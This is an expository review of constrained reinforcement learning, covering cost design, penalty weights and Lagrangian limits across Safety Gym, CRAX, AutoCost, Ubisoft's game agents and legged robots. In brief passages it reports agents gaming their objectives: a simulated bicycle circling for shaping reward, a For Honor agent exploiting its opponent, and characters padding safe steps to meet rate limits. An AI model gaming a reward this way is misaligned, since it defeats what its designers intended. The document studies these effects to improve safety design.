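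The Lagrangian agents lost much of their reward, and nearly all of it on the four-legged Doggo. PPO, which ignored the cost, learned to make Doggo walk, but PPO-Lagrangian's average return with Doggo was 0.0. These results are now mainly of historical interest. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand, trained only three agents per environment and warned that better tuning might improve any of the algorithms.

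### Speed limits and graded hazards

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the benchmark on software that still received updates. It added new robots, tasks for several agents at once, more realistic camera images and a library of 16 algorithms. Its documentation gives a graded cost for hazards, equal to the weight times the robot's depth inside the circle. In a circle with a radius of 0.3 metres and a weight of 1, the cost is 0.3 at the centre and 0.05 at 5 centimetres inside the edge.

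Safety-Gymnasium also includes a velocity task, in which a robot earns more reward by running faster but must stay below a speed limit. Ji and colleagues describe the cost as the robot's speed, which would penalize even slow movement. The *Safe Velocity* documentation page instead defines the cost as 1 for each step above the limit and 0 otherwise. The four-legged ant has a limit of 2.62 metres per second, so it incurs the same cost at 2.7 as at 5. An ant that may exceed the limit in 25 steps therefore has an incentive to run as fast as it can during those steps.

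A more recent benchmark uses graded costs more widely. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, moved the simulation onto graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster. Their eight tasks use five forms of cost:

- **Hazards.** In some tasks, contact with a solid obstacle has a fixed cost. In others, the cost grows as the robot goes deeper into a marked area.
- **Velocity.** Each step above a speed limit has a fixed cost.
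- **Height.** A humanoid must walk under an imaginary low ceiling, and the cost is proportional to how far it rises above the permitted height.
- **Contact.** A six-legged spider must keep certain feet off the floor and incurs a cost for each forbidden foot that touches it.
- **Boundary.** Each step outside the permitted region has a fixed cost.

Even the graded hazard costs are zero outside the hazard, so they indicate how serious a violation is but give the agent no warning as it approaches the hazard.

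The form of a cost also changes how long a robot can stay in a hazard before reaching a limit of 25. Suppose the cost at the centre of a hazard is 1 and the robot is a tenth of the way from the edge to the centre. Under an indicator, it can stay there for 25 steps. If the cost grows in proportion to depth, as it does for round hazards in the Goal task, each step adds 0.1 and the robot can stay for 250 steps. In the Pathway task, where a walking robot must place its feet between hazards, the cost grows with the square of the depth. Each step then adds 0.01, so the robot would need 2,500 steps to reach the limit, and an episode lasts only 2,000. A designer who replaces an indicator with a graded cost therefore has to choose the limit again.

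A limit can also have no effect. On the easiest levels of the Pathway and Height tasks, PPO ignored the cost but still ended within the limit, with average costs of 15.0 and 20.2. Differences between algorithms on these levels concern only the reward.

### Subtracting the cost from the reward

Tomilin and colleagues also tested PPOCost, which subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1. They trained each algorithm for 500 million steps, ten times per task and level, and counted a policy as safe if its average cost was below 25. PPO-Lagrangian was safe on 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level, and its average cost on the other was 25.3. PPOCost was safe on 12, including seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level but only two at the hardest. The table gives the reward first and the cost second.

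| Task and level | PPO, ignoring the cost | PPOCost, fixed weight of 1 | PPO-Lagrangian, limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, level 1 | 36.6 / 100.4 | 27.1 / 10.2 | 34.3 / 24.9 |
| Point Goal, level 3 | 25.7 / 192.7 | 14.8 / 87.5 | 7.0 / 18.8 |
| Point Push, level 1 | 64.5 / 227.7 | 26.9 / 150.8 | 26.6 / 17.6 |
| Spider Lift, level 3 | 15.6 / 135.9 | 17.5 / 115.8 | 0.0 / 1.4 |
| Walker Pathway, level 3 | 11,024.5 / 36.7 | 4,302.8 / 8.9 | 2,076.2 / 14.8 |

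On the easiest Goal level, the fixed weight made PPOCost too cautious for a cost limit of 25. It used less than half of the limit and scored about 7 points less than PPO-Lagrangian. On the hardest Goal level, the same weight led to a cost more than three times the limit. Ray and colleagues had predicted that a weight that suits one environment might not suit another.

The Push result has a different explanation. PPOCost maximises reward minus cost, and its policy scored 26.9 − 150.8, or about −124. A robot that stood still in a safe place would have scored about 0. FOCOPS, an algorithm that enforces the limit while restricting how far the policy can change at each update, would have scored about 40, with a reward of 64.3 and a cost of 24.4. Training discounts later steps and these totals are undiscounted, but the gap is too large for discounting to explain. So the training failed to find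 a better policy, even though better ones existed with a cost weight of 1. A larger weight might or might not have fixed this.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to fixed penalties. Tomilin and colleagues varied the safety settings of five constrained algorithms but report no such tests for PPOCost. One weight did not suit all tasks, but a different fixed weight might have suited a particular task. On the hardest Pathway level, PPOCost earned the highest reward of any safe algorithm, about twice that of PPO-Lagrangian.

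PPO-Lagrangian's safe policies were not always useful either. It earned no reward at the hardest level of the spider task, where the robot may put only two of its six feet on the floor. FOCOPS and P3O, which raises a penalty weight while the agent exceeds the limit, found the best safe policy more often than PPO-Lagrangian but exceeded the limit on more tasks.

Settings unrelated to safety can change such rankings. PPO restricts how far each update may change the policy, and when Tomilin and colleagues tightened this restriction, the reward of PPO-Lagrangian on the easiest Push level rose from 25.3 to 81.2 at almost the same cost. Low rewards in earlier comparisons may therefore partly reflect poor tuning. The number of runs matters too. With three runs per task, as in the 2019 experiments, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the mean, compared with 22% for five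 runs. (The 2019 averages over 18 environments are less noisy than a result for a single one.)

The results give less support to the argument that constraints keep an agent safe during training. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian starts with a penalty weight of 0 and raises it only after violations have occurred. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, PPO-Lagrangian and P3O both exceeded the limit during training, although both met it at the end. P3O's average excess over the whole of training was larger than the limit itself. PPOPID, a version of PPO-Lagrangian that also responds to how quickly the cost is changing, had a smaller excess than PPO-Lagrangian wherever either exceeded the limit. Ray and colleagues had recognised in 2019 that an algorithm that keeps no record of past experience and builds no model of its world must keep having accidents to learn from them.

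### Whether constraints solve the specification problem or move it

One criticism of constraints is that a cost function can be as faulty as a reward function, so a constraint only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from one to the other. The same concern appears in research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their users intend. Much of that research tries to learn objectives from human data, because hand-written rules can omit a dangerous behaviour or unintentionally encourage a harmful one.

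Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn cost functions from such data too, and conjecture that constraints may make the learning easier. Splitting a specification into things to do and things to avoid narrows the possibilities the learning algorithm has to search. They also expect agents to satisfy safety requirements more reliably when these are constraints. Their experiments do not test these conjectures, because every cost in Safety Gym is a hand-written rule.

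CRAX supports the narrower claim that an algorithm which adjusts its own penalty weight can meet a stated limit on many different tasks. The designer still has to define a violation and choose the limit, and in these benchmarks both choices are often made to keep the test fair. HASARD (2025), by Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, sets its tasks in a first-person shooter game, where an agent may have to deliver items without exceeding its carrying load. According to the HASARD project page, each default cost limit should provide "a moderate challenge while allowing some margin for error".

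That is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but a designer who copies such a limit into a real application is copying a number chosen to set the difficulty of a task. CRAX uses a limit of 25 for episodes of 200 to 2,000 steps. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, this allows unsafe behaviour in 12.5% of the steps in the shortest episodes and 1.25% in the longest. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

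The speed limits in Safety-Gymnasium have a similar origin. Each is half the top speed a robot reached after a million steps of PPO training, so it depends on how well PPO learned to run and is unrelated to the damage a collision would do. Between two versions of the benchmark, the humanoid's limit fell from 2.35 to 1.41 metres per second, which made a speed of 2 metres per second unsafe where it had been safe before. The limit for the one-legged hopper rose from 0.37 to 0.74.

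## AutoCost: reshaping the cost around a hazard

A cost limit of 25 lets an agent spend 25 steps of every episode in danger. A designer who wants no violations can set the limit to zero, but the agent may not meet it. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) reports that two of the Safety Gym algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, still had violations after their policies had settled when they were trained with a limit of zero. With a limit of 0.5, the average cost did fall to 0.5. The researchers suspected that the cost function was the problem and tried several replacements, first by hand and then with an automated search.

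### Why agents miss a limit of zero

In theory, a limit of zero on the average cost rules out violations if no step can have a negative cost, because any violation would raise the average above zero. But the learning algorithm has to estimate the average from a sample of episodes, and a cost that appears only during violations becomes rarer as the agent improves.

He and colleagues updated the policy after every 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes of Safety Gym's usual length. If one episode in 100 still contains a violation, about 74% of these batches contain none and so give the algorithm no example of what to avoid. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* expresses this as an effective sample size, the number of episodes multiplied by the fraction that incur any cost. Here it is 0.3 episodes per batch, but it would be close to 30 with a dense cost.

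The main text of *AutoCost* describes the usual costs as indicators, but its appendix gives hazards a cost equal to the robot's depth inside the circle, as the Safety-Gymnasium documentation does. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same formula. Only pillars have a fixed cost of 1 for contact. If the appendix is right, the agents kept entering hazards even though deeper entries had higher costs, so grading a cost by severity is not enough to eliminate violations.

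The first remedy was a negative cost limit. An agent whose costs are never negative can't meet such a limit, so the algorithm always treats the policy as unsafe. CPO then updates the policy only to reduce cost. It came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with −1, but lost much of its reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

He and colleagues say that a negative limit leaves the Lagrangian penalty about the same at each update. But in the simplest form of the method, the penalty weight would keep rising for as long as the cost exceeded the limit. A more likely explanation is that the weight has little effect in a batch without violations, because it multiplies a cost of zero.

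### Three costs based on distance

He and colleagues then replaced the original cost with costs that depend on the robot's movements outside the hazard. In the table, *d<sub>t</sub>* is the robot's distance to the nearest hazard or obstacle after step *t*.

| Cost of step *t* | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved closer: max(*d*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − *d<sub>t</sub>*, 0) | No violations, poor reward | Almost no violations, satisfactory reward |
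| Indicator of approach: 1 if *d*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − *d<sub>t</sub>* ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | No violations, very poor reward | Almost no violations, very poor reward |
| Signed change: *d*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − *d<sub>t</sub>* | Violations continued | Violations continued |

Under the first cost, a limit of zero means that the robot's distance from the nearest hazard must never decrease. A robot that starts 2 metres away and moves out to 3 metres must not return to 2. In the Goal task, the target jumps to a new place after each success, so a robot that obeyed the limit would soon have no target it could reach. This would explain CPO's poor reward. PPO-Lagrangian presumably earned its reward by exceeding the limit on the new cost while staying out of the hazards.

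This cost also does not penalize the violation itself, so a robot that has driven to the centre of a hazard can stay there without incurring further cost.

The approach indicator assigns the same cost to a movement of 1 millimetre toward the hazard as to one of 10 centimetres. Because the formula uses ≥, an agent also incurs a cost of 1 per step when it stands still or circles a hazard at a constant distance. An agent that has to get a metre closer incurs less total cost by moving fast, though most designers would want the opposite incentive. The total is 20 at 5 centimetres per step and 100 at 1 centimetre per step.

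### Why the signed change fails

He and colleagues attribute the failure of the signed change to its negative values. A robot that moves away from a hazard receives a negative cost, which can offset the cost of moving towards one, so a limit of zero no longer means what it should. Adding up the costs of an episode without discounting shows how completely they offset each other:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(d_{t-1}-d_t)=(d_0-d_1)+(d_1-d_2)+\dots+(d_{T-1}-d_T)=d_0-d_T$$

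Every distance between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel in what is called a telescoping sum. The total depends only on where the robot started and finished, so it doesn't show whether the robot entered any hazards in between.

Suppose a robot starts 2 metres from a hazard, drives straight through it and stops 3 metres away on the other side. Its total cost is 2 − 3 = −1, which is within the limit, so the constraint allows the trip despite the violation. A second robot starts 2 metres away and stops safely at 1 metre. Its total cost is 2 − 1 = 1, which exceeds the limit, so the constraint forbids this trip even though it is safe.

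He and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so the intermediate distances don't cancel exactly. But being a metre closer to the hazard for one step adds at most 0.01 to the total, and the robot can offset this by spending other steps further away.

### Potential-based shaping

The same cancellation is useful when a designer wants to guide an agent without changing its task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which extra rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their answer is *potential-based shaping*, an extra reward of the form

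$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for a step from state *s* to state *s′*. The *potential* Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Over an episode of *T* steps, the discounted extra rewards telescope to γ<sup>*T*</sup>Φ(*s<sub>T</sub>*) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>). The first term shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer, and the second depends only on the starting state. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. Without discounting, the final state must have a potential of zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that an extra reward of any other form may change the optimal policy, unless the designer can assume more about the task.

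Klassen's 2016 lecture on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* uses the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain a point by going forward and back, and can do this repeatedly. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each state towards the goal, a step back also loses the 3 extra points, and the round trip loses 2 points, as it did originally. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

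Subtracting the signed change in distance from the reward adds *d<sub>t</sub>* − *d*<sub>*t*−1</sub> at each step, which is potential-based shaping with Φ = *d* and no discounting. If all episodes end at the same potential, this term can help an agent learn but can't change which policy is best. It therefore fails as the only cost in a constraint, because it can't make driving through a hazard worse than driving around it. The first cost in the table gives no credit for moving away, so its total doesn't cancel. This lets it forbid an approach, for the same reason that the bicycle's bonus could reward riding in circles.

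The guarantee concerns the optimal policy, not the speed of learning, which depends on the potential. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals substantially reduced learning time. In one of their tests, an agent crossed a grid where its moves sometimes went in an unintended direction, and the potential was a rough estimate of the number of steps left.

### Searching for a cost automatically

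None of the costs that He and colleagues wrote by hand gave both algorithms zero violations and a good reward, so they turned to an evolutionary search. They kept the original cost and added the output of a small neural network, whose parameters they searched for. The network receives eight readings from the robot's lidar, a distance sensor, and passes them through four hidden units to a single output. This takes 41 parameters: 36 for the hidden units and 5 for the output. The search ran as follows:

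1. Create 50 networks with random parameters.
2. For each network, train one agent with CPO and one with PPO-Lagrangian, using the combined cost and a limit of zero.
3. Rank the networks by the average *original* cost of their two agents, and keep the best five. If more than five networks reach zero, keep the five with the highest reward.
4. Create the next generation by adding random noise to the parameters of these five networks or rescaling them, and return to step 2.

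Step 3 matters because a network ranked by its own cost could come first by assigning a low cost to everything. No network in the first generation eliminated violations, but more and more did in later generations. The search took 54 hours on a computer with two graphics cards, compared with about 4 hours for an ordinary training experiment. It also trained every agent from scratch, and the agents committed violations as they learned, so it is practical only in a simulator.

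AutoCost selected the network with the highest reward among those that had reached zero violations. This network outputs a high cost next to a hazard, which acts as a safety margin. With it, both algorithms soon stopped violating the original constraint, but neither reduced the combined cost to zero.

To prevent negative costs, He and colleagues used a sigmoid function, whose output is always above zero. If that function produces the final output, no policy can meet a limit of zero on the combined cost, so the algorithm always treats the policy as unsafe, as it does with a negative limit. But the added cost falls as the robot moves away from a hazard, so even a batch without violations contains information about how to become safer. In this experiment, the constraint works as shaping, and the evidence that the agent is safe comes from measuring the original cost separately.

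The agents still needed the original cost to eliminate violations. When He and colleagues trained them on the network's output alone, both algorithms still produced some violations, though these were much rarer than with the original cost alone.

### Transfer, lost reward and wider margins

The search used only the Point robot, which had to reach goals among hazards. He and colleagues then tested the chosen network on other tasks without searching again, with five runs for each. Both algorithms reached zero violations when the robot had to push a box, when pillars replaced the hazards, and when the Car robot replaced Point. With the four-legged Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian succeeded. The added cost couldn't help CPO, which hadn't learned to make Doggo walk and earned no meaningful reward with or without the cost.

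The abstract of *AutoCost* describes the agents' performance as comparable to that of agents without the added cost. However, He and colleagues acknowledge that in the experiments the network lowered the reward of both algorithms because the agents became more cautious. They also warn that other algorithms may need a stricter cost, and that the network depends on features of Safety Gym. A designer with a different simulator would have to run the search again.

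A simpler alternative is to draw a wider circle around each hazard and penalize the agent for entering it. He and colleagues tried margins of several sizes. A "3x" margin also eliminated violations with both algorithms, but the agents earned much less reward than with the network. If 3x means three times the radius, the forbidden area is nine times as large, which leaves the robot far fewer routes.

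This comparison favours the search, which trained agents on at least 50 networks per generation and could pick the safe one with the highest reward. He and colleagues suggest this selection as a reason for the search's advantage. Finer adjustment of the margin might have closed some of the gap, but a hand-made margin requires the size of each hazard and the robot's exact distance from it, while the network requires only the lidar readings.

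Margins also help when an agent learns from recordings that contain few or no violations. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, a language model writes the cost function, and a trained model of the robot's movements simulates where each recorded state could lead. The simulations are meant to find irrecoverable states, such as that of the car that can no longer stop. The movement model's errors build up with every simulated step. With a wider margin, the simulation reaches an "unsafe" state sooner, after fewer errors. The paper reports improvements of more than 400% in safety performance on Safety-Gymnasium tasks whose recordings contained no violations.

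### Spreading a cost without changing its total

Margins and approach costs penalise behaviour that isn't a violation, so they change which policies the constraint allows. A robot that passes 5 centimetres from a hazard is safe under the original cost but may exceed the limit under the new one. A designer can also make a cost denser by spreading the cost of a violation over the steps that led to it. If each episode keeps the same total, the constraint allows the same policies as before.

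In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to recordings that a supervisor stopped at the first unsafe step. A stopped episode has a total cost of 1 and any other episode 0, but nothing indicates which earlier action caused the trouble. They train a neural network to predict an episode's total cost from its first *t* steps. The cost of each step is the change in the prediction, and a correction at the last step makes up any difference from the true total.

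Suppose the network's predictions for a four-step episode are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the episode ends in a violation. The steps' costs are 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.3. A correction of 0.1 raises the last cost to 0.4, so the total is 1. The third step receives the largest share because the predicted risk rose most there.

These costs also form a telescoping sum, but they add up to the episode's recorded outcome. Gelo and colleagues prove that redistribution changes neither which policies meet the limit nor which policy is best. Because of the correction, this holds however poor the predictions are. A step can have a negative cost, for example when the robot moves out of danger and the prediction falls. Negative costs do no harm here because the totals are right, although He and colleagues had concluded from the signed change in distance that costs must not be negative.

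The proof adds up costs without discounting, although the paper defines its decision problem with a discount. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 counts for about 0.61 at step 50 and about 0.82 if redistribution moves it to step 20. A policy that met a limit before redistribution could therefore exceed it afterward.

Gelo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car in motorway traffic and on a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a spherical hazard. For each task, they recorded 5,000 episodes from agents trained to maximise reward and ignore safety. For the car, they also tried recordings of random driving and an equal mixture of the two. The learning algorithm kept the new policy close to the recorded behaviour and adjusted a Lagrange multiplier on the cost. One version used the redistributed costs, another used the original cost at the stopping point, and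 a third used the output of a classifier trained to recognise dangerous steps. A fourth version ignored cost.

Redistribution reduced violations roughly fivefold. For the car, reward did not differ significantly from that of the version that ignored cost (*p* = 0.35), but with five runs per method, the test could easily have missed a moderate loss. The reduction in violations held for all three kinds of driving data. The redistributed cost was also less sensitive to labelling errors than the other two costs when the researchers moved the stopping points by up to 15 steps or reversed the labels of 20% of the episodes.

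Maps of the algorithms' learned cost estimates show why redistribution might help. With the original cost, the estimates were close to zero even dangerously near another vehicle, whereas with redistribution they rose gradually as the car approached traffic. But a dense cost doesn't stop an agent from avoiding the task. With a strict limit, the car stayed far from other vehicles and left the motorway entirely, and the robot arm stayed away from the hazard even when this meant missing its target.

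The network that spreads the cost learns which situations tend to precede violations, but those situations may not cause them. If drivers in the recordings often brake shortly before a collision, the network could assign part of the cost to braking. *TraCeS* (2025) also learns a cost for each step from labels on whole episodes, and covers cases where the designer knows neither the cost function nor the limit. According to Gelo and colleagues, it requires collecting new labels during training, which isn't possible with a fixed set of recordings.

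Both methods start from a yes-or-no label, so their graded costs reflect how likely a violation is but not how bad it would be. Both papers propose severity labels as future work. The proof by Gelo and colleagues doesn't require the total to be 1, so a designer could give a scrape a total of 1 and a fatal crash a total of 50, and spread both over the earlier steps in the same way.

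## Ubisoft's game characters: limits on violations instead of penalty weights

A designer who gives a scrape a cost of 1 and a fatal crash a cost of 50 has to justify one ratio. A video game character may have to follow five rules at once, and penalising violations inside the reward then requires five weights. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how hard such weights are to find and proposed that designers instead state how often the character may break each rule.

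Poorly chosen rewards are a practical problem for Ubisoft, the games company where the study's first two authors were interns. A Ubisoft agent trained to play the combat game *For Honor* learned to run away and then ambush its opponent. This earned a high reward by exploiting a weakness in the hand-coded opponent, but it was not what the designer wanted.

### Searching for penalty weights

In the test, a character has to reach a green tile in a small arena. It gets a reward of 1 for arriving, plus a small shaping reward for getting closer. It should also look at a marker at least 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. Whenever it breaks a rule during a step, that rule's weight is subtracted from the reward.

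Roy and colleagues tried every combination of seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the task reward. They trained each agent for 3 million steps and tested it over 1,000 episodes.

| Rules | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All obeyed the rule, and many also navigated well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 obeyed both rules and navigated well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None obeyed all three rules and navigated well |

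Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the tile, but avoiding lava often does. The two successful pairs of weights were 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0. Since the grid covered every combination, 0.10 with 1.0 and 0.25 with 2.0 must have failed. A designer therefore can't tune each weight separately.

Some weights might still work, even though all 343 runs failed. Neighbouring values on the grid differ by a factor of about two on average, and the useful range can be narrower than that. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), which tuned rewards for a four-legged robot, a stability penalty improved performance up to a weight of 10 and ruined it at 12. But a finer grid would take a lot of compute. The search with three rules already took about a billion training steps, and seven values for each of five rules would need 16,807 runs.

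### Limits as permitted frequencies

The alternative uses only indicator costs, with a separate limit for each rule. An indicator's average over many steps is the share of steps in which the character broke the rule, so the designer can set the limit as a percentage. In Ubisoft's example of a character that jumps too much, it is easier to limit jumping to 10% of the time than to decide how many points each jump should lose.

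Limits on other kinds of cost often require a preliminary experiment. Roy and colleagues point out that the FOCOPS experiments began by training an agent without constraints to see what range of costs to expect. The speed limits in Safety-Gymnasium came from a similar run.

Indicators also let the designer reverse a rule easily, by replacing the cost *c* with 1 − *c*. If the designer instead turns a penalty inside the reward into a bonus, an agent that earns the bonus at every step may put off finishing the episode.

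A character can meet a limit on the share of steps spent in violation by adding safe steps to its trip, which wouldn't help it meet a limit on total cost. Suppose it spends 2 steps of a 100-step trip in lava, or 2%, when the limit is 1%. If it waits on safe ground for another 100 steps before touching the tile, the share falls to 1%, although it has spent just as long in the lava.

### Two repairs to the training method

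If the character takes a long time to learn a rule, the Lagrangian method can raise that rule's weight enough to destabilise training. To demonstrate this, Roy and colleagues required a character never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replaced that requirement with an achievable limit after 7.5 million steps. By then the weight had grown so much that the character's performance collapsed.

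Their remedy is to normalise the weights so that they always add up to 1:

$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Here *K* is the number of rules, *z<sub>k</sub>* is a number that the algorithm raises or lowers for rule *k*, and *a*<sub>0</sub> is a fixed number for the task reward. The task reward gets the weight that the rules leave over. With five rules, if *a*<sub>0</sub> and every *z<sub>k</sub>* are 0, each rule and the task reward have a weight of one sixth. If *z<sub>k</sub>* rises to 5 for one rule while the others stay at 0, that rule's weight becomes 97%. A rule can therefore dominate training, but its weight can't exceed 100%. Training remained stable in the test with the impossible rule.

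Normalisation leaves the task reward in this example with a weight of only 0.65%, so the character may learn to obey the rules by never attempting the task. Roy and colleagues therefore add a *bootstrap constraint*, which requires the character to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. The weight of this constraint rises while the character falls short, and the task reward uses either this weight or its own, whichever is larger. The character can then break some rules while it learns to reach the goal and reduce its violations afterwards, but the limits it must finally meet stay the same.

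### Results in the small and large environments

The full experiments used these limits:

| Requirement | Arena | OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | at least 99% | at least 80% |
| Not looking at the marker | at most 10% | at most 10% |
| Off the ground | at most 40% | at most 40% |
| In lava | at most 1% | at most 0.1% |
| Below the minimum energy | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Above the speed limit | at most 1% | no rule |

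In the Arena, Roy and colleagues trained each version five times for 10 million steps. Without constraints, the character quickly learned to reach the goal but exceeded all five limits. With the five limits and normalised weights, it obeyed the rules but failed at the task, although it could do both when given any one rule alone. Adding the success constraint let it reach the goal within all the limits, and also applying that constraint's weight to the task reward made learning much faster.

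OpenWorld is a much larger map with mountains, tunnels, multi-storey buildings and 50 pads that throw the character into the air. The character learned to complete the task there while respecting four rules, but needed up to 50 million steps. Roy and colleagues report no search over penalty weights in OpenWorld, so the result shows that the method scales but doesn't show whether it beats weighted penalties there.

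Ubisoft states that moving to OpenWorld required no change to the settings of the Lagrangian part of the algorithm. However, Roy and colleagues list the weights' learning rate as 0.03 in the Arena and 0.00005 in OpenWorld. The designer no longer has to choose penalty weights, but evidently still has to do some tuning.

### Recovering severity with several limits

A limit of "at most 1% of steps" still ignores severity, like any limit on an indicator cost. A designer can bring severity back by giving each level of harm its own indicator and limit. For a robot that moves among obstacles, these might be:

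| Indicator is 1 if the robot hits something at | Limit | Steps allowed in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| any speed | 1% | 1,000 |
| more than 0.5 m/s | 0.1% | 100 |
| more than 2 m/s | 0.01% | 10 |

A crash at 3 metres per second counts against all three limits, so a robot can't meet one of them by hitting harder. Suppose instead that one limit covered only contacts up to 0.5 metres per second and another only those between 0.5 and 2. A robot with 1,050 gentle contacts and 20 moderate ones would exceed the gentle limit of 1,000. It could meet that limit by hitting harder in 50 of the gentle cases, leaving 1,000 gentle and 70 moderate contacts. With overlapping limits, all 1,070 contacts would still count towards the limit of 1,000.

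Separate limits for each level of harm also rule out trades that a single graded cost allows. If the cost equals the speed at impact, a robot can make up for one crash at 5 metres per second by avoiding 50 bumps at 0.1. With separate limits, avoiding bumps doesn't allow the robot any extra crashes. The designer has to decide how often each level of harm is tolerable, but not how many bumps are as bad as one crash.

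Within the top level, the robot has no incentive to crash at 3 metres per second instead of 10 unless the designer adds another level. Each level adds a constraint, so three kinds of harm with three levels each require nine. In the algorithm of Roy and colleagues, each constraint needs its own weight and its own neural network to estimate future costs. Five rules stopped the character from learning its task until Roy and colleagues added the success constraint.

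The strictest limits are the hardest to enforce because most batches contain no violation, as in the AutoCost experiments. In the Arena, a batch is the latest 2,000 steps. If severe crashes occur independently in exactly 0.01% of steps, which is the limit, about 82% of batches contain none, and the weight falls after each of them. A single crash raises a batch's rate to 0.05%, five times the limit, so the weight rises sharply. Batches of 100,000 steps would contain ten severe crashes on average, but the algorithm could then adjust its weights only one fiftieth as often.

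### Constraints against weighted penalties on robots

Recent work on robots suggests that a limit can be easier to tune than a penalty weight even when there is only one cost to control. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BRUCE, a 70-centimetre humanoid robot, to walk with less energy. They tried nine penalty weights for energy, from 0.001 to 0.1. Small weights saved too little energy and large ones made the robot fall. A Lagrangian method with a limit of 60 joules per 24-second episode produced stable walking. On the real robot, the motors used 1.75 watts with this method and 3.91 watts with a weighted penalty, at about the same speed.

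The designers still had to search for the limit. They tested five values between 20 and 100 joules, starting from the roughly 100 joules that ordinary training used. The advantage of a limit in joules is that it has a physical meaning, so the designers knew where to look. Starting the Lagrangian weight at 0 probably also helped, because the robot could learn to walk before saving energy became important. Gradually phasing in a fixed penalty might have had some of the same benefit.

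Weighted penalties do better when researchers tune them carefully. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025), a simulated quadruped had to walk without tilting more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). With a fixed penalty chosen by grid search, it broke this limit three times in 25,000 training steps. A standard method that adjusts the weights gradually let the robot tilt by about 20 degrees. But the fixed penalty made the robot walk slowly, at about 0.3 metres per second.

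Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong got their robot to 0.6 metres per second, with one violation in 50,000 steps, by recalculating the weights at every time step. They divide each tilt by its limit, square the results and subtract their sum from 1 to get the task reward's weight, which is set to 0 if the result is negative. If the robot leans sideways at half the limit and doesn't lean forwards or backwards, the weight is 0.75. At the limit, the weight is 0 and the robot learns only to reduce its tilt. The method therefore responds before a violation, unlike a Lagrange multiplier that starts at 0.

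Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, also found a weighted penalty hard to beat. They wanted a humanoid to walk without jerky movements, and set stricter limits for its arms than for its legs. With well-chosen penalties, the robot exceeded the acceleration limit for its upper body in 0.15% of steps, compared with 0.31% and 0.89% for two older constraint methods. The comparison with the first method is unfair, because the researchers trained it with the looser leg limits for the whole body and then judged the arms by the stricter ones.

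DeCap, the method Panchal and colleagues developed, reduced the rate to 0.10% but earned slightly less task reward than the weighted penalties. On the real robot, it cut the average acceleration of the upper-body joints from 3.82 to 1.75 radians per second squared. DeCap handles severity without a separate constraint for each level. It treats every step as having some probability of ending the episode, which would forfeit all later reward. This probability starts to rise at 70% of a limit and keeps rising as the robot goes further past the limit. When Panchal and colleagues moved the starting point to 50%, training collapsed and the robot exceeded the upper-body acceleration limit in 3.5% of steps.

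In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) took the idea of treating the task as a constraint further by removing the reward altogether. They trained a six-legged robot to stand up, with the task expressed as limits on its final pose and its chance of falling. The robot succeeded in simulation, while agents trained with five hand-designed rewards did not. Five designs are far from a full search, and Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that no reward could work.

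The tests also show that adding a rule can worsen behaviour that no rule covers. After a rule against the robot's body touching the floor was added, contact fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, but the fastest leg swing rose from 3.0 to 8.9 radians per second. Adding a rule against fast swings reduced that speed to 1.1, but contact rose to 1.0%, even though the limit on contact was zero. These figures are averages over only ten runs, so some of the changes in contact may be due to chance.

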